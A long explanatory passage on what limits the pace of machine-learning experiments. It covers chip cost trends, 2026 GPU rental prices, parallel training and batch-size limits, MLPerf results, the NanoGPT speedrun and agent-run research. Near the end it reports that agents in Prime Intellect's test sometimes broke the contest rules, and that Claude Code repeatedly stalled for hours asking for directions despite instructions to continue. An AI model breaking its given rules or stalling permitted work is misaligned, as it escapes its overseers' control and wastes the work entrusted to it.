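| Skipping zeros | 2 times |

These multiply to 1,000. Sparsity, or skipping zeros, means setting half of a network's weights to zero in a regular pattern so the chip can skip multiplying by them.

The share for transistors is surprisingly small, since people often credit shrinking transistors for faster computers. But the causes overlap, because smaller transistors provided some of the room on the chip for matrix units and extra multipliers. Power use also more than doubled over the same period, though Dally doesn't list it as a cause.

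The estimate comes from Nvidia, the manufacturer, and applies more to running networks than to training them. It compares 32-bit operations on the 2012 chip with 8-bit operations on the H100, and it assumes half the weights are zero. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to a similar Nvidia comparison, known as Huang's law, because mixing number formats of different lengths nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

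According to the table of specifications, the H100 is about 250 times as fast as the K20X for ordinary training in 16-bit numbers without skipped zeros. That gain is a quarter of Dally's figure, and it includes the switch from 32 to 16 bits.

Better software has also made training faster. Dally cites results from MLPerf, a set of standard tasks that companies use to compare their systems. Within two and a half years of the first A100 results, software improvements had made the same chips up to 2.5 times as fast. The newer H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in those first results, although its peak speed is only 3.2 times the A100's.

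### How much computing a dollar buys

A faster chip shortens an experiment, but it makes the experiment cheaper only if the chip's price rises proportionally less than its speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release prices of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled about every five years. Since 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, speed per dollar doubled roughly every two years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, gives a slightly faster rate. Since 2023, the computing performance per average dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49% a year, after inflation. At that rate, the chips for a fixed amount of computing cost a third less each year. Spending on the largest training runs has grown much faster, multiplying by about 3.5 each year.

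Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100 and the closely related H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, which accounted for almost 80% of spending by the end of 2025. The two main Blackwell versions, the GB200 and GB300, offered 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100.

The average depends heavily on that one change of generation because the data cover only 12 quarters, ending in 2025. Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66% a year, but a longer comparison supports the central figure. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys around 37 times as much. Over nine years, that is also about 49% a year.

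Epoch AI scores chips by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does twice as many operations in 8 bits as in 16, so its score is the same for both. A researcher who can switch to shorter numbers therefore gains more than the trend shows. But the trend uses peak speeds, and real runs may improve less. It also counts Google's and Amazon's chips at what they cost those companies, which is probably less than an outside customer would pay.

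### What chips cost to rent in 2026

Many researchers rent chips, and rental prices rose for much of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chips for rent without a long contract had sold out. By mid-2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* (2026), only a few of the smaller cloud companies still offered one-year rentals, and some wanted the whole year's rent in advance.

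The hourly rent for an H100 rose too, from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 in early September. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news report, takes these prices from Ornn, a trading platform for computing. The report attributes the increase to companies that rented older chips because they couldn't get enough of the newer ones.

The earlier example of a 10^21 FLOP run, which takes eight chips about 3.6 days, uses 694 chip-hours. On H100s it would have cost:

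| Type of rental | Date | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | October 2025 | $1.70 | $1,180 |
| One-year contract | March 2026 | $2.35 | $1,630 |
| Hourly | August 2026 | $2.69 | $1,870 |
| Hourly | September 2026 | $3.28 | $2,280 |

*LinMix*, a large project, used 51,000 H100-hours, which would have cost about $30,000 more to rent by the hour in September than in August.

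Renting a newer chip would have made a run much faster but only slightly cheaper. In September, Ornn's price for a B200, a Blackwell chip, was $6.75 an hour, about 2.1 times that of an H100. The B200's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 2.3 times as high, so at equal utilization it would have finished the same run in less than half the time, for around 10% less.

Rental prices for chips fell late in the year. In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. According to the Chinese news agency 财联社's account of that article, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks. The account attributes the drop to costlier financing, delays in building data centers, and new US export controls, which left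 extra chips in the American market. Ornn's hourly price for a B200 fell less, by 8.8% between November 8 and 24.

Even after these falls, the short-term rent of a B200 in November was 28% higher than in May, and one-year contracts cost 22% more, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

Scarcity made experiments more expensive in 2026, at least for researchers who had to rent chips at current prices. Companies that already owned chips or had signed long contracts didn't pay more for each run, although owners gave up more rental income by using the chips themselves. Rental prices fell unevenly in November. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, but Elon Musk said that prices for the large clusters used to train big models were still rising.

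## Splitting one training run across many chips, and where the gain stops

Researchers can also shorten a run by using more chips at once, but dividing the work always takes some time. Past a certain number of chips, adding more hardly shortens the run.

### Dividing the examples or the network

The most common way to divide a run is data parallelism, in which every chip works on different examples. With eight chips and a batch of 1,024 examples, one training step goes like this:

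1. Each chip starts with a complete, identical copy of the network's parameters.
2. The program gives each chip 128 of the 1,024 examples.
3. Each chip runs its examples through the network and calculates how every parameter should change to reduce the error. This set of corrections is the gradient.
4. The chips exchange their gradients and average them. Apart from rounding, the average equals the gradient that one chip would have calculated from all 1,024 examples.
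5. Each chip applies the averaged gradient to its own copy, so all copies are identical again when the next batch arrives.

The calculation in each step now takes an eighth of the time, but the exchange in step 4 is extra work. Its size depends on the number of parameters, not on how many examples each chip has processed, so adding chips doesn't shrink it. Suppose the calculation takes 10 seconds on one chip and the exchange always takes 0.1 seconds. A step then takes 1.1 seconds on ten chips, 0.2 seconds on 100 and 0.11 seconds on 1,000, so the last tenfold increase in chips cuts the time by less than half.

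Data parallelism in this form works only if the whole network fits in each chip's memory. For bigger networks, researchers use model parallelism, in which each chip holds only part of the network. One chip can hold the first few layers and the next chip can hold the layers after them, or several chips can each hold a slice of every layer. The chips must pass intermediate results to each other during the forward and backward passes, so they communicate more often than in data parallelism. Large runs usually combine the two methods.

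### From 1,000 machines to three

In an early example from Google, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million images from the internet. They used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores for three days. They spread the network over many machines and updated it asynchronously, meaning that groups of machines sent in their corrections without waiting for each other. This avoids idle time, but some corrections are out of date when they arrive because the parameters have since changed.

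Few researchers had 1,000 machines, but Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained networks of the same size in a couple of days on three machines with four graphics cards each. With 16 machines, they could train a network of 11 billion parameters.

Their main obstacle was communication. A graphics card of the time could hold about 250 million parameters, which take up one gigabyte. The card could calculate a gradient in milliseconds per image, but sending a gigabyte to another machine over an ordinary Ethernet network took at least eight seconds. Even at 10 milliseconds per image, one card could process a batch of 96 images in about a second. Splitting that batch between machines would have saved less than a second of calculation and added at least eight seconds of waiting.

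Coates and colleagues got around this in two ways. They bought InfiniBand, a network used in supercomputers, which at its top speed moves a gigabyte in about 0.14 seconds. They also used model parallelism, giving each card one region of the image and the units that process it. This worked well because each unit in their neural network was connected to only a small patch, so the cards mostly exchanged data along the borders of their regions.

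Google's cluster was also slower than its size suggests. Epoch AI's estimate of 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP over three days averages 2.3 trillion FLOP/s for all 16,000 cores combined. The main routines that Coates and colleagues wrote ran at 0.7 to 0.9 trillion FLOP/s on a single card. Ignoring communication, three cards could therefore calculate about as fast as the cluster did on average.

### From ten days to 18 minutes

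DAWNBench, a public contest to train a network to a fixed accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection, provides the clearest record of what more chips can do. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) reports that the training time fell from 10 days and 4 hours in October 2017 to 18 minutes in September 2018. The later run was about 800 times faster and cost less than a ninth as much.

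A run that takes 1/800 of the time and costs a ninth as much costs about 90 times as much per hour. If hourly cost reflects the amount of hardware, using more hardware at once accounts for a factor of up to 90 in the 800-fold speedup, and getting more training out of each dollar accounts for the remaining factor of roughly nine.

The factor of nine reflects both better chips and better methods. A change of chips may explain much of it, since Nvidia's V100 came out in 2017 with almost six times the peak speed of the chip before it.

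Using so much hardware at once was possible only because researchers had learned to train with very large batches. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) lists ImageNet runs with batches of 8,000 to 64,000 images. A batch of 64,000 can give 1,000 chips 64 images each, but the network then gets only about 19 updates in each pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million images. For years researchers had used much smaller batches, partly because nobody had found the settings that make large ones work. Large batches often fail unless the learning rate follows an unusual schedule, such as a slow rise at the start.

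Researchers who trained programs to play Atari video games used the extra speed to make runs both shorter and larger. According to Dorner's figures, a program called DQN took 9.5 days to learn from 200 million video frames per game in 2015. In 2019, MuZero used tens of Google's TPUs to process 100 times as many frames (20 billion) in a nineteenth of the time (12 hours).

### What the newest MLPerf results show

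MLPerf, the set of standard tasks mentioned earlier, provides a more recent series of training times. Companies train a given model until it reaches a given quality and publish the time. For the largest models, these times don't cover a full training run. The test with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, starts from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a partly trained network. The test with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, also starts from a checkpoint and ends when the loss on validation data reaches 3.6, according to MLCommons (2026), the consortium that runs MLPerf. The test with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B starts from random weights.

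The round published in November 2026 shows the effect of better chips. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system finished the DeepSeek-V3 test in about four minutes and the older GB300 in about eight, each using 1,024 chips, according to Nvidia (2026). Nvidia's headline figure of "up to 2x" comes from this test alone. On the other six tests, which used 64 to 128 chips, the new system was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

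Better methods can speed up training more than a new generation of chips. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), which collects statements from companies in the June round, Hewlett Packard Enterprise describes training Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of GB300 chips. The first attempt took 475 minutes. On the same hardware, shortening the warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises, cut this to 158 minutes, and a smaller batch cut it to 50. The first settings were probably a poor fit for a single rack, so this is more a correction than a breakthrough, but it shows how much a bad batch size can slow training.

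The effect of using more chips varies a great deal. The table gives June results for two models. The DeepSeek-V3 times all come from the cloud company CoreWeave, and the Llama times from ASUS, CoreWeave and Nvidia's list of fastest results, in that order:

| Model | Chips | Time (minutes) | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 5.54 | 189 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4,096 | 3.09 | 211 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |
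| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 73.5 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 16.5 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 4.46 | 76 |

CoreWeave's own training times show diminishing returns, although it tells customers that they can speed up training "without seeing diminishing returns". Doubling the number of chips made the run 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the number again sped it up by a further factor of only 1.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, using 128 times as many chips made the run about 16 times as fast, so it took almost eight times as many chip-hours. This comparison is rough because the three Llama entries used slightly different Blackwell chips and software. But the result was similar for another small model, gpt-oss 20B, which Lambda and CoreWeave both trained on B200 chips. Training took 96 minutes on eight chips and 27 minutes on 64, so eight times as many chips made it 3.6 times as fast.

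Other results come much closer to the ideal. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin chips in the November round cut the time for DeepSeek-V3 from 16 minutes to about four. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports that, in an earlier round, the Llama 3.1 405B test reached 90% of the ideal speedup between 512 and 8,192 chips. Training scales better when a big model is split across a moderate number of chips than when a small model is split across many.

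Once adding chips brings diminishing returns, switching to better chips can speed up a run about as much as doubling the number of chips. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 chips made CoreWeave's run 1.5 times as fast. In the same round, GB300 systems ran up to 60% faster than older GB200 systems, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026).

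### Why larger batches stop helping

Part of the shortfall comes from the mathematics of training and would remain even if chips could communicate instantly. Researchers have to make the batch larger to keep more chips busy, and that helps only if the network then learns in fewer steps.

A batch is a random sample of the data, so its gradient is an estimate of the whole dataset's gradient. With a very small batch, the estimate is mostly noise. Doubling the batch halves the variance of the estimate, so the program can safely make a bigger adjustment. Once the batch is so large that the estimate is almost exact, doubling it again doubles the work for almost no benefit.

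McCandlish and colleagues measure where this change happens with a number called the gradient noise scale. In its simple form, it is the variance of the gradient from one example to another, added up over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If B is the batch size, the progress that one step can make is

progress = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ B)

When the batch size equals the noise scale, a training step makes half the maximum possible progress. With a batch a tenth that size, a step makes 9% of the maximum, and with a batch ten times that size, it makes 91%.

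For a whole run, the same reasoning leads to a trade-off between the number of steps, S, and the number of examples processed, E:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

Here S_min is the smallest number of steps that can reach a given loss, which would take enormous batches, and E_min is the smallest number of examples, which would take tiny ones. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. At that size, both brackets equal 1, so the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of examples. Cutting the run to 1.1 times the minimum steps makes the first bracket 0.1, so the second must be 10, and the run processes 11 times the minimum number of examples.

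For example, take a network that needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 million examples. Its critical batch size is 1,000. If each chip handles ten examples per step, a step takes one second and communication costs nothing, the choices look like this:

| Batch size | Chips | Steps | Examples | Run time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 110,000 | 11 million | 31 hours | 306 |
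| 1,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 20 million | 5.6 hours | 556 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 110 million | 3.1 hours | 3,056 |

The first tenfold increase in chips makes the run 5.5 times as fast and less than twice as expensive. The second speeds it up by only another factor of 1.8 and multiplies the cost by another 5.5. With this method, the run would take at least 10,000 steps, or 2.8 hours, however many chips were used.

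McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", so the evidence for it is mainly experimental. In tests on eight tasks, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. That is a loose fit, but the largest useful batch varied far more between tasks, from tens of thousands for ImageNet to millions for a program that played the video game Dota 2. The noise scale also rises as the loss falls, because the true gradient shrinks relative to the noise, so a batch that is too large to be efficient at the start of a run may be efficient near the end.

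### Measurements for language models

For language models, researchers count the batch in tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) sets its batch sizes with a formula that Zhang and colleagues had fitted to measurements a year earlier:

critical batch size = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

This gives a critical batch size of about 390,000 tokens for a run on one billion tokens, and about 4.1 million for a run on 152 billion. The larger run has 152 times as much data, but its critical batch size is about 11 times as big. Even with enough chips to use the critical batch size, the larger run needs about 37,000 steps, compared with about 2,600 for the smaller one. More chips can process part of the extra data in parallel, but the rest makes the run longer.

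*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on 10.4 billion tokens with four batch sizes, from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, and the learning rate retuned for each. Going from the smallest batch to the largest cut the number of steps from about 40,000 to about 5,000. The best loss hardly changed, staying within 0.001 up to a batch of 1 million and within 0.004 at 2 million. The critical size was therefore probably above 2 million, while the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives only about 1.2 million for that amount of data.

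The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the training methods and the definitions of critical batch size both differed. McCandlish and colleagues define it as the size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of examples, while these language model studies define it as the size beyond which the loss gets noticeably worse. The critical batch size is best treated as a rough range that a better training method can move. If a new method doubles it, a company can use about twice as many chips before reaching the same limit.

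### Waiting for other chips

Communication often limits a run before the critical batch size does. Links between chips are much faster than when Coates and colleagues faced an eight-second wait. Those inside a Vera Rubin rack carry up to 3.6 trillion bytes per second for each chip, so a gigabyte takes about 0.3 milliseconds. But chips have also become thousands of times faster, and the neural networks they train are much larger, so chips still spend a lot of time waiting for data. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, reports in MLCommons' collection that doubling the number of chips in its clusters achieved 76–80% of the ideal twofold speedup, making a run 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast.

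Models like DeepSeek-V3 require especially heavy communication between chips. They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. This saves arithmetic, but the experts are on different chips, so the chips must exchange tokens and results in every layer that uses experts. The MLPerf version limits this traffic by sending each token to experts on at most four servers. CoreWeave tries to keep groups of experts within one rack, where the links are fastest, and warns that communication can take up most of the running time if they are spread over several racks.

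A slow chip can also delay the whole run, because in ordinary data parallelism every chip has to wait for the slowest one before starting the next step. If each chip has a one in 10,000 chance of stalling during a step, perhaps because it has overheated, stalls will delay about one step in 1,250 with eight chips and more than half of all steps with 8,192. CoreWeave therefore checks temperatures, network links and chip speeds across the whole cluster before a large run.

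Adding chips without enlarging the batch avoids the waste of oversized batches, but it makes the chips less efficient. Each chip gets a smaller share of the batch, so it multiplies smaller matrices and runs further below its peak speed. Exchanging gradients still takes as long as before.

### Which runs more chips can shorten

Extra chips shorten a run most when the model is large, the batch is well below its critical size and the links between chips are fast. The DeepSeek-V3 test met these conditions, and it ran almost four times as fast on 1,024 chips as on 256.

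Small networks benefit much less. Karpathy's copy of the 1989 zip-code network learned from one image at a time, so there was no batch to divide, and splitting such a tiny network between chips would have taken more time than it saved. A larger batch could have been divided among more chips, but it would also have changed the experiment.

A run at its critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps, so larger batches can make it at most twice as fast. To speed it up further, researchers need a training method that takes fewer steps, or they need to make each step faster with better chips, better links between chips or a better division of the model.

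None of these limits applies to separate experiments, because they don't exchange gradients. A company with a large cluster can therefore use more chips to try more ideas at once, even when adding chips wouldn't make any single experiment finish sooner.

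## How waiting time shapes what researchers try

A company with a large cluster can test many ideas at once, but each result still takes as long as its training run. The length of that wait affects which experiments researchers start at all. Jeffrey Dean of Google summed this up on a slide that he showed in two talks, *Large-Scale Deep Learning With TensorFlow* in 2016 and *Scaling Machine Learning with TensorFlow* in 2017:

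| Turnaround time | Dean's comment |
|---|---|
| Minutes or hours | "Interactive research! Instant gratification!" |
| 1–4 days | Tolerable, with many parallel experiments in place of interactive work |
| 1–4 weeks | High-value experiments only; "progress stalls" |
| More than a month | "Don't even try" |

These categories are Dean's judgment as a practitioner, and he put no data on the slide. They also leave a gap between "tolerable" and the range where progress stalls, and AlexNet's five to six days of training would fall in it.

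The weeks-long runs of the 1990s partly support Dean's scale. LeCun's group at Bell Labs hadn't considered networks that would have needed several months of training, but its most accurate digit reader took 35 days to train, which is past Dean's limit, and the result was worth the wait. A run that long makes sense when researchers already have good reason to expect a useful result, but it's a poor way to test doubtful ideas. If one idea in 35 works, as in Karpathy's search with an AI agent, month-long tests done one after another would produce an improvement about every three years.

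In the 2016 talk, Dean also gave an example in which training an image network took 79.3 hours on one graphics chip and 2.6 hours on 50. Using 50 chips took about 1.6 times as many chip-hours, but the researcher could see the result the same afternoon instead of three days later.

*Fathom* (Adolf, Rama and colleagues, 2016), a study of computing hardware for neural networks, summarized Dean's point as a rule that research productivity is inversely proportional to turnaround time. That goes further than the slide and overstates the gain, because a faster chip doesn't shorten the time researchers need to think, write code and read results. Under the rule, cutting a run from one day to five minutes would make a researcher 288 times as productive.

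### How many rounds fit into a year

Suppose a researcher works on one question at a time and needs each result before preparing the next experiment. Then

rounds per year = 365 ÷ (run time in days + human time in days)

The table compares a person who needs two days of work per round with an AI agent that needs one hour. Both figures are illustrative.

| Run time | Rounds with 2 days of human work | Share of that round spent waiting | Rounds with 1 hour of agent work |
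|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11 | 94% | 12 |
| 21 days | 16 | 91% | 17 |
| 7 days | 41 | 78% | 52 |
| 1 day | 122 | 33% | 350 |
| 1 hour | 179 | 2% | 4,380 |
| 5 minutes | 182 | 0.2% | 8,086 |

If each round takes two days of human work, cutting the run from 21 days to one day lets a researcher complete almost eight times as many rounds. Cutting it again to five minutes adds only 50%, although the second cut is far larger in proportion. Even an infinitely fast computer would allow no more than about 182 rounds a year.

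An agent removes most of that limit, but only if the runs are short. It completes 44 times as many rounds a year as the person does when runs take five minutes, but only one more when they take 21 days. People who use agents therefore have a strong reason to pick questions that a short run can answer. The AI company Recursive did so, and its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* explains that the test problems suit automated research because they have quick feedback, clear measures of success and fairly little random variation.

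The formula counts rounds rather than discoveries, and later rounds usually bring smaller gains. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives some idea of how quickly the gains shrink. The company, which trains models and builds research tools, let 18 language models work unattended on the same problem, in 153 attempts. Each model had to reduce the number of training steps a small network needed to reach a given loss. The models started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the best human method took 2,600.

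The most successful model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got down to 3,010 steps in the first day and to 2,726 after 8.7 days. It closed 41% of the gap to the human record in the first day and another 41% over the next week or so, so almost nine times as much research time roughly doubled the gain. The exact ratio doesn't mean much, because this is a single attempt that Prime Intellect chose to continue because it looked promising. But it suggests that a researcher with ten times as many rounds shouldn't expect ten times the progress.

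### Parallel runs and successive rounds

Dean suggests in his slide that researchers run many experiments in parallel when each takes a few days. They learn as much this way as by running the experiments one at a time if no run depends on the results of the others, as when they compare five learning rates.

Extra machines also save time when researchers repeat an experiment. Two runs of the same program can end with slightly different losses because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so a small improvement is hard to tell from luck. Prime Intellect accepted a new record only if the program trained eight times from fixed random starting points and its average loss beat the target by a set margin. A program would pass this test by luck alone about once in a thousand tries. With eight machines, the eight runs would take no longer than one.

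Parallel runs are less useful when researchers should use each result to choose the next experiment. Suppose a company can afford 1,000 one-day runs. If it uses 1,000 machines, it gets all the results after one day, but its researchers have to choose every experiment in advance. If it uses ten machines, the work takes 100 days, but the researchers can change their plans after each day's results.

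Changes to a network affect each other. If a researcher has 20 possible changes, testing each one alone takes 20 runs, but testing every combination takes 2^20, or more than a million. Researchers usually avoid this by keeping a change that helps and testing the next one on top of it, so the tests have to happen in successive rounds.

Prime Intellect's logs contain several cases in which an earlier result stopped being valid. Claude Opus 5 retried a setting it had already tuned, this time with its newer training method, and set a new record. Kimi K3 added a new way of scaling the updates and then found that two components behind its previous record had become useless. Claude Fable 5 looked for pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. A single large batch of tests on the original method could not have produced any of these discoveries unless it happened to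 include the right combinations. Prime Intellect didn't run a mostly parallel search for comparison, so we don't know how much slower one would have been.

Many searches combine both approaches. In the 2017 talk, Dean described a program that designs networks. It proposes ten, trains them for a few hours and uses their losses to improve its next proposals. If each round takes three hours, the program can learn from its results eight times a day. More machines would let it try 100 networks per round, but it would still get only eight rounds a day.

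People can also fill the waiting time with other projects. With 21-day runs and two days of work per round, a researcher could keep 11 projects going and get about 175 results a year, though each project would still advance by only 16 rounds.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of research with very short runs comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use one machine with eight H100 chips and train on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, until the validation loss reaches 3.28. The contest started from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Because everyone uses the same chips, the faster training times can't be due to newer hardware.

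The first program took 45 minutes. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time to 1.43 minutes. Later records cut it to 39.9 seconds, and in October *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a run of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the first.

Such short runs make tiny improvements worth pursuing. Most records since January 2025 have cut the time by less than 3%, and many by less than 1%. To check a gain of this size, a researcher can repeat a 100-second run eight times on one machine in about 13 minutes. Eight repeats of a 21-day run would take 168 days, and few researchers would wait that long to confirm a 1% gain.

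It's less clear that shorter runs sped up progress. The first 20 records took about eight months and made training 15 times as fast, cutting the time to about three minutes. The next 57 took about 14 months and only doubled the speed. Records came more often in the second period, about four a month instead of two or three, but each one achieved less. As METR points out, the history leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many experiments each improvement took. Still, the shorter wait didn't make up for the loss of easy gains.

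Many of the early gains came from catching up with published research. METR estimates that techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, techniques that contestants adapted made it another 3 times as fast, and new inventions made it another 1.6 times as fast. Most of the inventions came later, when there were fewer published techniques left to copy.

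Software engineering mattered too, though in at least one period it saved less time than changes to the network and the training method. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes. Ten machine learning ideas saved about 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved about nine.

Progress sped up again after March 2026, mostly because of two records that together made training ten times as fast. Both used tables of short word sequences. Brunborg noticed that the machine's ordinary processors were mostly idle during training, and used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists which tokens most often follow a given sequence. The network receives the most common ones as extra input and learns how much weight to give them.

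The hints help most with text that the network has probably never seen in training. On passages from books such as *Moby-Dick*, which appear only one to five times in the hint text, the loss was 3.4 to 4.6 without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with them. The typical probability the network gave the correct next token therefore rose from 1–3% to 83–97%. However, most of the overall gain came from common phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

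### What worked on larger models

Findings from such small models are useful mainly if they also hold for bigger ones. The clearest success is Muon, an optimizer that appeared in the contest's third record. An optimizer is the part of a training program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Muon adjusts each matrix of changes so that a few directions don't dominate it. METR reports that the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted Muon.

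One success among 77 records doesn't establish a success rate, and METR doesn't give one. It warns that training a network of 124 million parameters probably differs a lot from training one with more than 100 billion. The gain from Brunborg's table, for example, might shrink in larger models. A large model that trains on far more text can learn many common phrases without help, although it too may struggle with passages it has seen only once or twice.

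Improvements have carried over across smaller increases in network size. Karpathy's agent found its 20 improvements on a network with 12 layers, and according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), they also worked on one with 24. On the larger network, they cut the time to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy then told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun's code. He wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that this second search cut the time to 1.65 hours. The changes that helped included two from the speedrun: a component that blends each token's data into the next token's, and an extra connection that skips some layers.

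### Leaving the experiments to an agent

In Karpathy's *autoresearch*, an agent carries out each round without a person taking part. The program has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the network and the training procedure, all of which the agent may change. The third contains instructions in plain English, which a person writes and improves over time.

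The agent edits the training code, trains for five minutes and checks the loss on validation data. It keeps the change if the loss has fallen and otherwise goes back to the previous version. Karpathy expects the agent to run about 100 experiments in a night. A person who needed two days of work for each experiment would take 200 days to run that many.

Karpathy's search averaged more than 14 attempts an hour, so some runs must have overlapped or lasted less than five minutes. Recursive has since used its own automated system on the autoresearch task, and the system's best program reached the previous record's loss 1.3 times as fast.

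Agents haven't yet removed human time completely. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier test in which two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, made about 10,000 runs in two weeks. The runs used about 14,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H200, an average of 1.4 chip-hours per run, or around ten minutes on a machine with eight chips.

Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times over the two weeks. They mostly checked on the agents, but sometimes they had to act because an agent had broken the contest rules or spent too long on one method. Claude Code also kept stopping to ask for directions, though it had been told to carry on. It was idle for about 22 hours of its first session. One pause lasted two and a half hours, long enough for fifteen ten-minute runs, and ended only when a person told it to continue.

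Claude Code eventually cut the number of training steps to 2,930, 2% fewer than the best human method at the time, but it relied heavily on ideas that people had published. The gain from thousands of quick experiments therefore also depends on how well an agent chooses them. In Prime Intellect's later test, the agents had no internet access and models such as Claude Fable 5 worked for days, which suggests that newer agents need less supervision.

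### How hardware favors some ideas

How long an experiment takes also depends on how well the idea suits the available chips. LeCun argues that research tools "fashion our thoughts more than we care to admit." He says that before neural networks revived around 2013, much research in computer vision and machine learning was arguably limited to what was easy to program in Matlab, a language for mathematical work.

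Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, developed this argument in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of the time, even though other ideas may be better. In Hooker's account, neural networks had little success for decades on ordinary processors, until researchers found that graphics cards suited them.

The formula for rounds per year shows one way this can happen. Suppose two ideas need the same amount of arithmetic, but one uses the chip only a tenth as efficiently. If the efficient idea takes one day to test, the other takes ten. With two days of human work per round, researchers can complete 122 rounds a year on the efficient idea but only 30 on the slower one. They therefore have fewer chances to fix the slower idea's problems, so it may look worse in a comparison even if it would have been better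 after the same number of rounds.

Chip designers can then widen the gap by building for already popular methods. Adolf and colleagues surveyed 16 papers on deep learning hardware from leading conferences. Nearly half tested their designs on the same network, AlexNet. Only two covered recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and were then the best method for speech recognition and language. Adolf and colleagues found no recent hardware research on reinforcement learning.

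The main reply is that programmable chips weaken this effect. A researcher with a new kind of network can write a program for a graphics chip instead of waiting years for someone to build a specialized chip. LeCun's own history supports this. He blames the failure of early neural network chips partly on their inflexibility, and credits the success of graphics chips to their wide availability, general usefulness, programmability and good software.

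Better software can also make unusual ideas run fast. FlexAttention is a tool for programming different versions of attention, the method a language model uses to weight earlier tokens by relevance. One speedrun record came from adopting it, and METR reports that this change made training 30% faster.

A chip that can run almost any program still runs some much faster than others. To multiply every number in a large table by two, for example, the chip reads two bytes, does one multiplication and writes two bytes for each 16-bit number. An H100 can move about 3,400 billion bytes a second, so it can do at most 850 billion of these multiplications a second, less than a thousandth of its peak speed. A network that spent most of its time on such steps would be far slower than one that mostly multiplied large matrices.

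Programmers can often combine small steps so that the numbers stay on the chip between them, and several speedrun records came from doing this. But it takes skill and time, so people are more likely to do it for an idea that already looks promising.

Researchers train on batches partly because of hardware. LeCun writes that there is no algorithmic reason to process several examples together on one chip, and that researchers do it because it's an easy way to keep the chip busy. For research, he would prefer chips that reach full speed with very small batches.

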